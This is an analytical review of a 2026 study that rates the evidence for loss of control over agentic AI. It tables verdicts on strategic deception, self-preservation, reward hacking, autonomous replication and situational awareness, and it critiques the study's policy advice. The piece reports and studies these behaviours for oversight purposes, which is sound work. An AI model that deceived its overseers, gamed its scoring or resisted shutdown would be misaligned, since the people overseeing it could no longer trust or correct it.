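*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure plausibility in this debate. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of their systems, and the team wanted to know how good the evidence for that risk is.

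They listed eight properties that writers on the subject consider necessary for AI to escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. They then chose 19 studies that had tested AI systems for these properties. Three team members rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They classed a study that failed any of these criteria as "speculative". A study with mostly cautionary ratings counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one with mostly good ratings counted as strong evidence.

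| Property | Studies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation | 2 each | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |

(Some studies tested more than one property. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the way a system is scored, and goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training but not the world outside it.)

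They summarise this by judging loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome, so it doesn't mean that the risk is low. They cite Glette-Iversen and colleagues, for whom plausibility combines a judgement of likelihood with a judgement of the knowledge behind it, but rate only the evidence themselves because they think a probability would be hard to justify. This may confuse readers who know Lohn's usage, in which a catastrophe is highly plausible when little evidence counts against it. The same thin evidence could therefore make loss of control weakly plausible in one report and almost certainly plausible in the other.

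The headline verdict makes loss of control look more plausible than the table supports. If all eight properties are necessary, the case for loss of control can be no stronger than the case for the least supported property. The evidence leans against situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Uuk and colleagues avoid this problem by not combining the properties, since nobody has a tested model of how they interact. They also found that the verdict on situational awareness was the least stable. Stricter raters would have called it highly implausible, and more lenient ones weakly plausible.

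The evidence is also old. The team stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and the systems studied are at least a generation behind. The following summer, OpenAI's agents attacked real targets. The 19 studies lacked this kind of evidence, but a single incident can't show how often such incidents happen.

Uuk and colleagues draw policy advice from their verdict, explicitly applying the precautionary principle. They recommend that regulators keep investing in tests of dangerous capabilities, monitor AI systems after release and support independent evaluators. They also advise against dismissing the risk or taking resources away from risks with better evidence.

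The advice to gather more evidence is reasonable because the harm would be severe and testing is cheap, but both were clear before anyone rated the 19 studies. The studies add little support, since the team says even very weak evidence is a reason to look for more and so would have given the same advice if every property had come out as speculative. Research is worth paying for only if it can change what a government does. Uuk and colleagues warn that for the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests. If so, more research could leave the verdict at "weakly plausible" indefinitely, and a government would have to decide about restrictions without the evidence it had been waiting for.

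Their advice on priorities doesn't follow from the ratings. They tell regulators to "calibrate attention proportionally" to the quality of the evidence, but a poorly documented risk can be much larger than a well-documented one. They acknowledge this when they ask regulators to expect less evidence for loss of control than for simpler risks. An AI office with 50 staff to divide between loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons needs to know how much harm each is likely to do and how much of it the staff could prevent. The office can use ratings of the studies to judge how far to trust estimates of these amounts, but someone still has to make the estimates.
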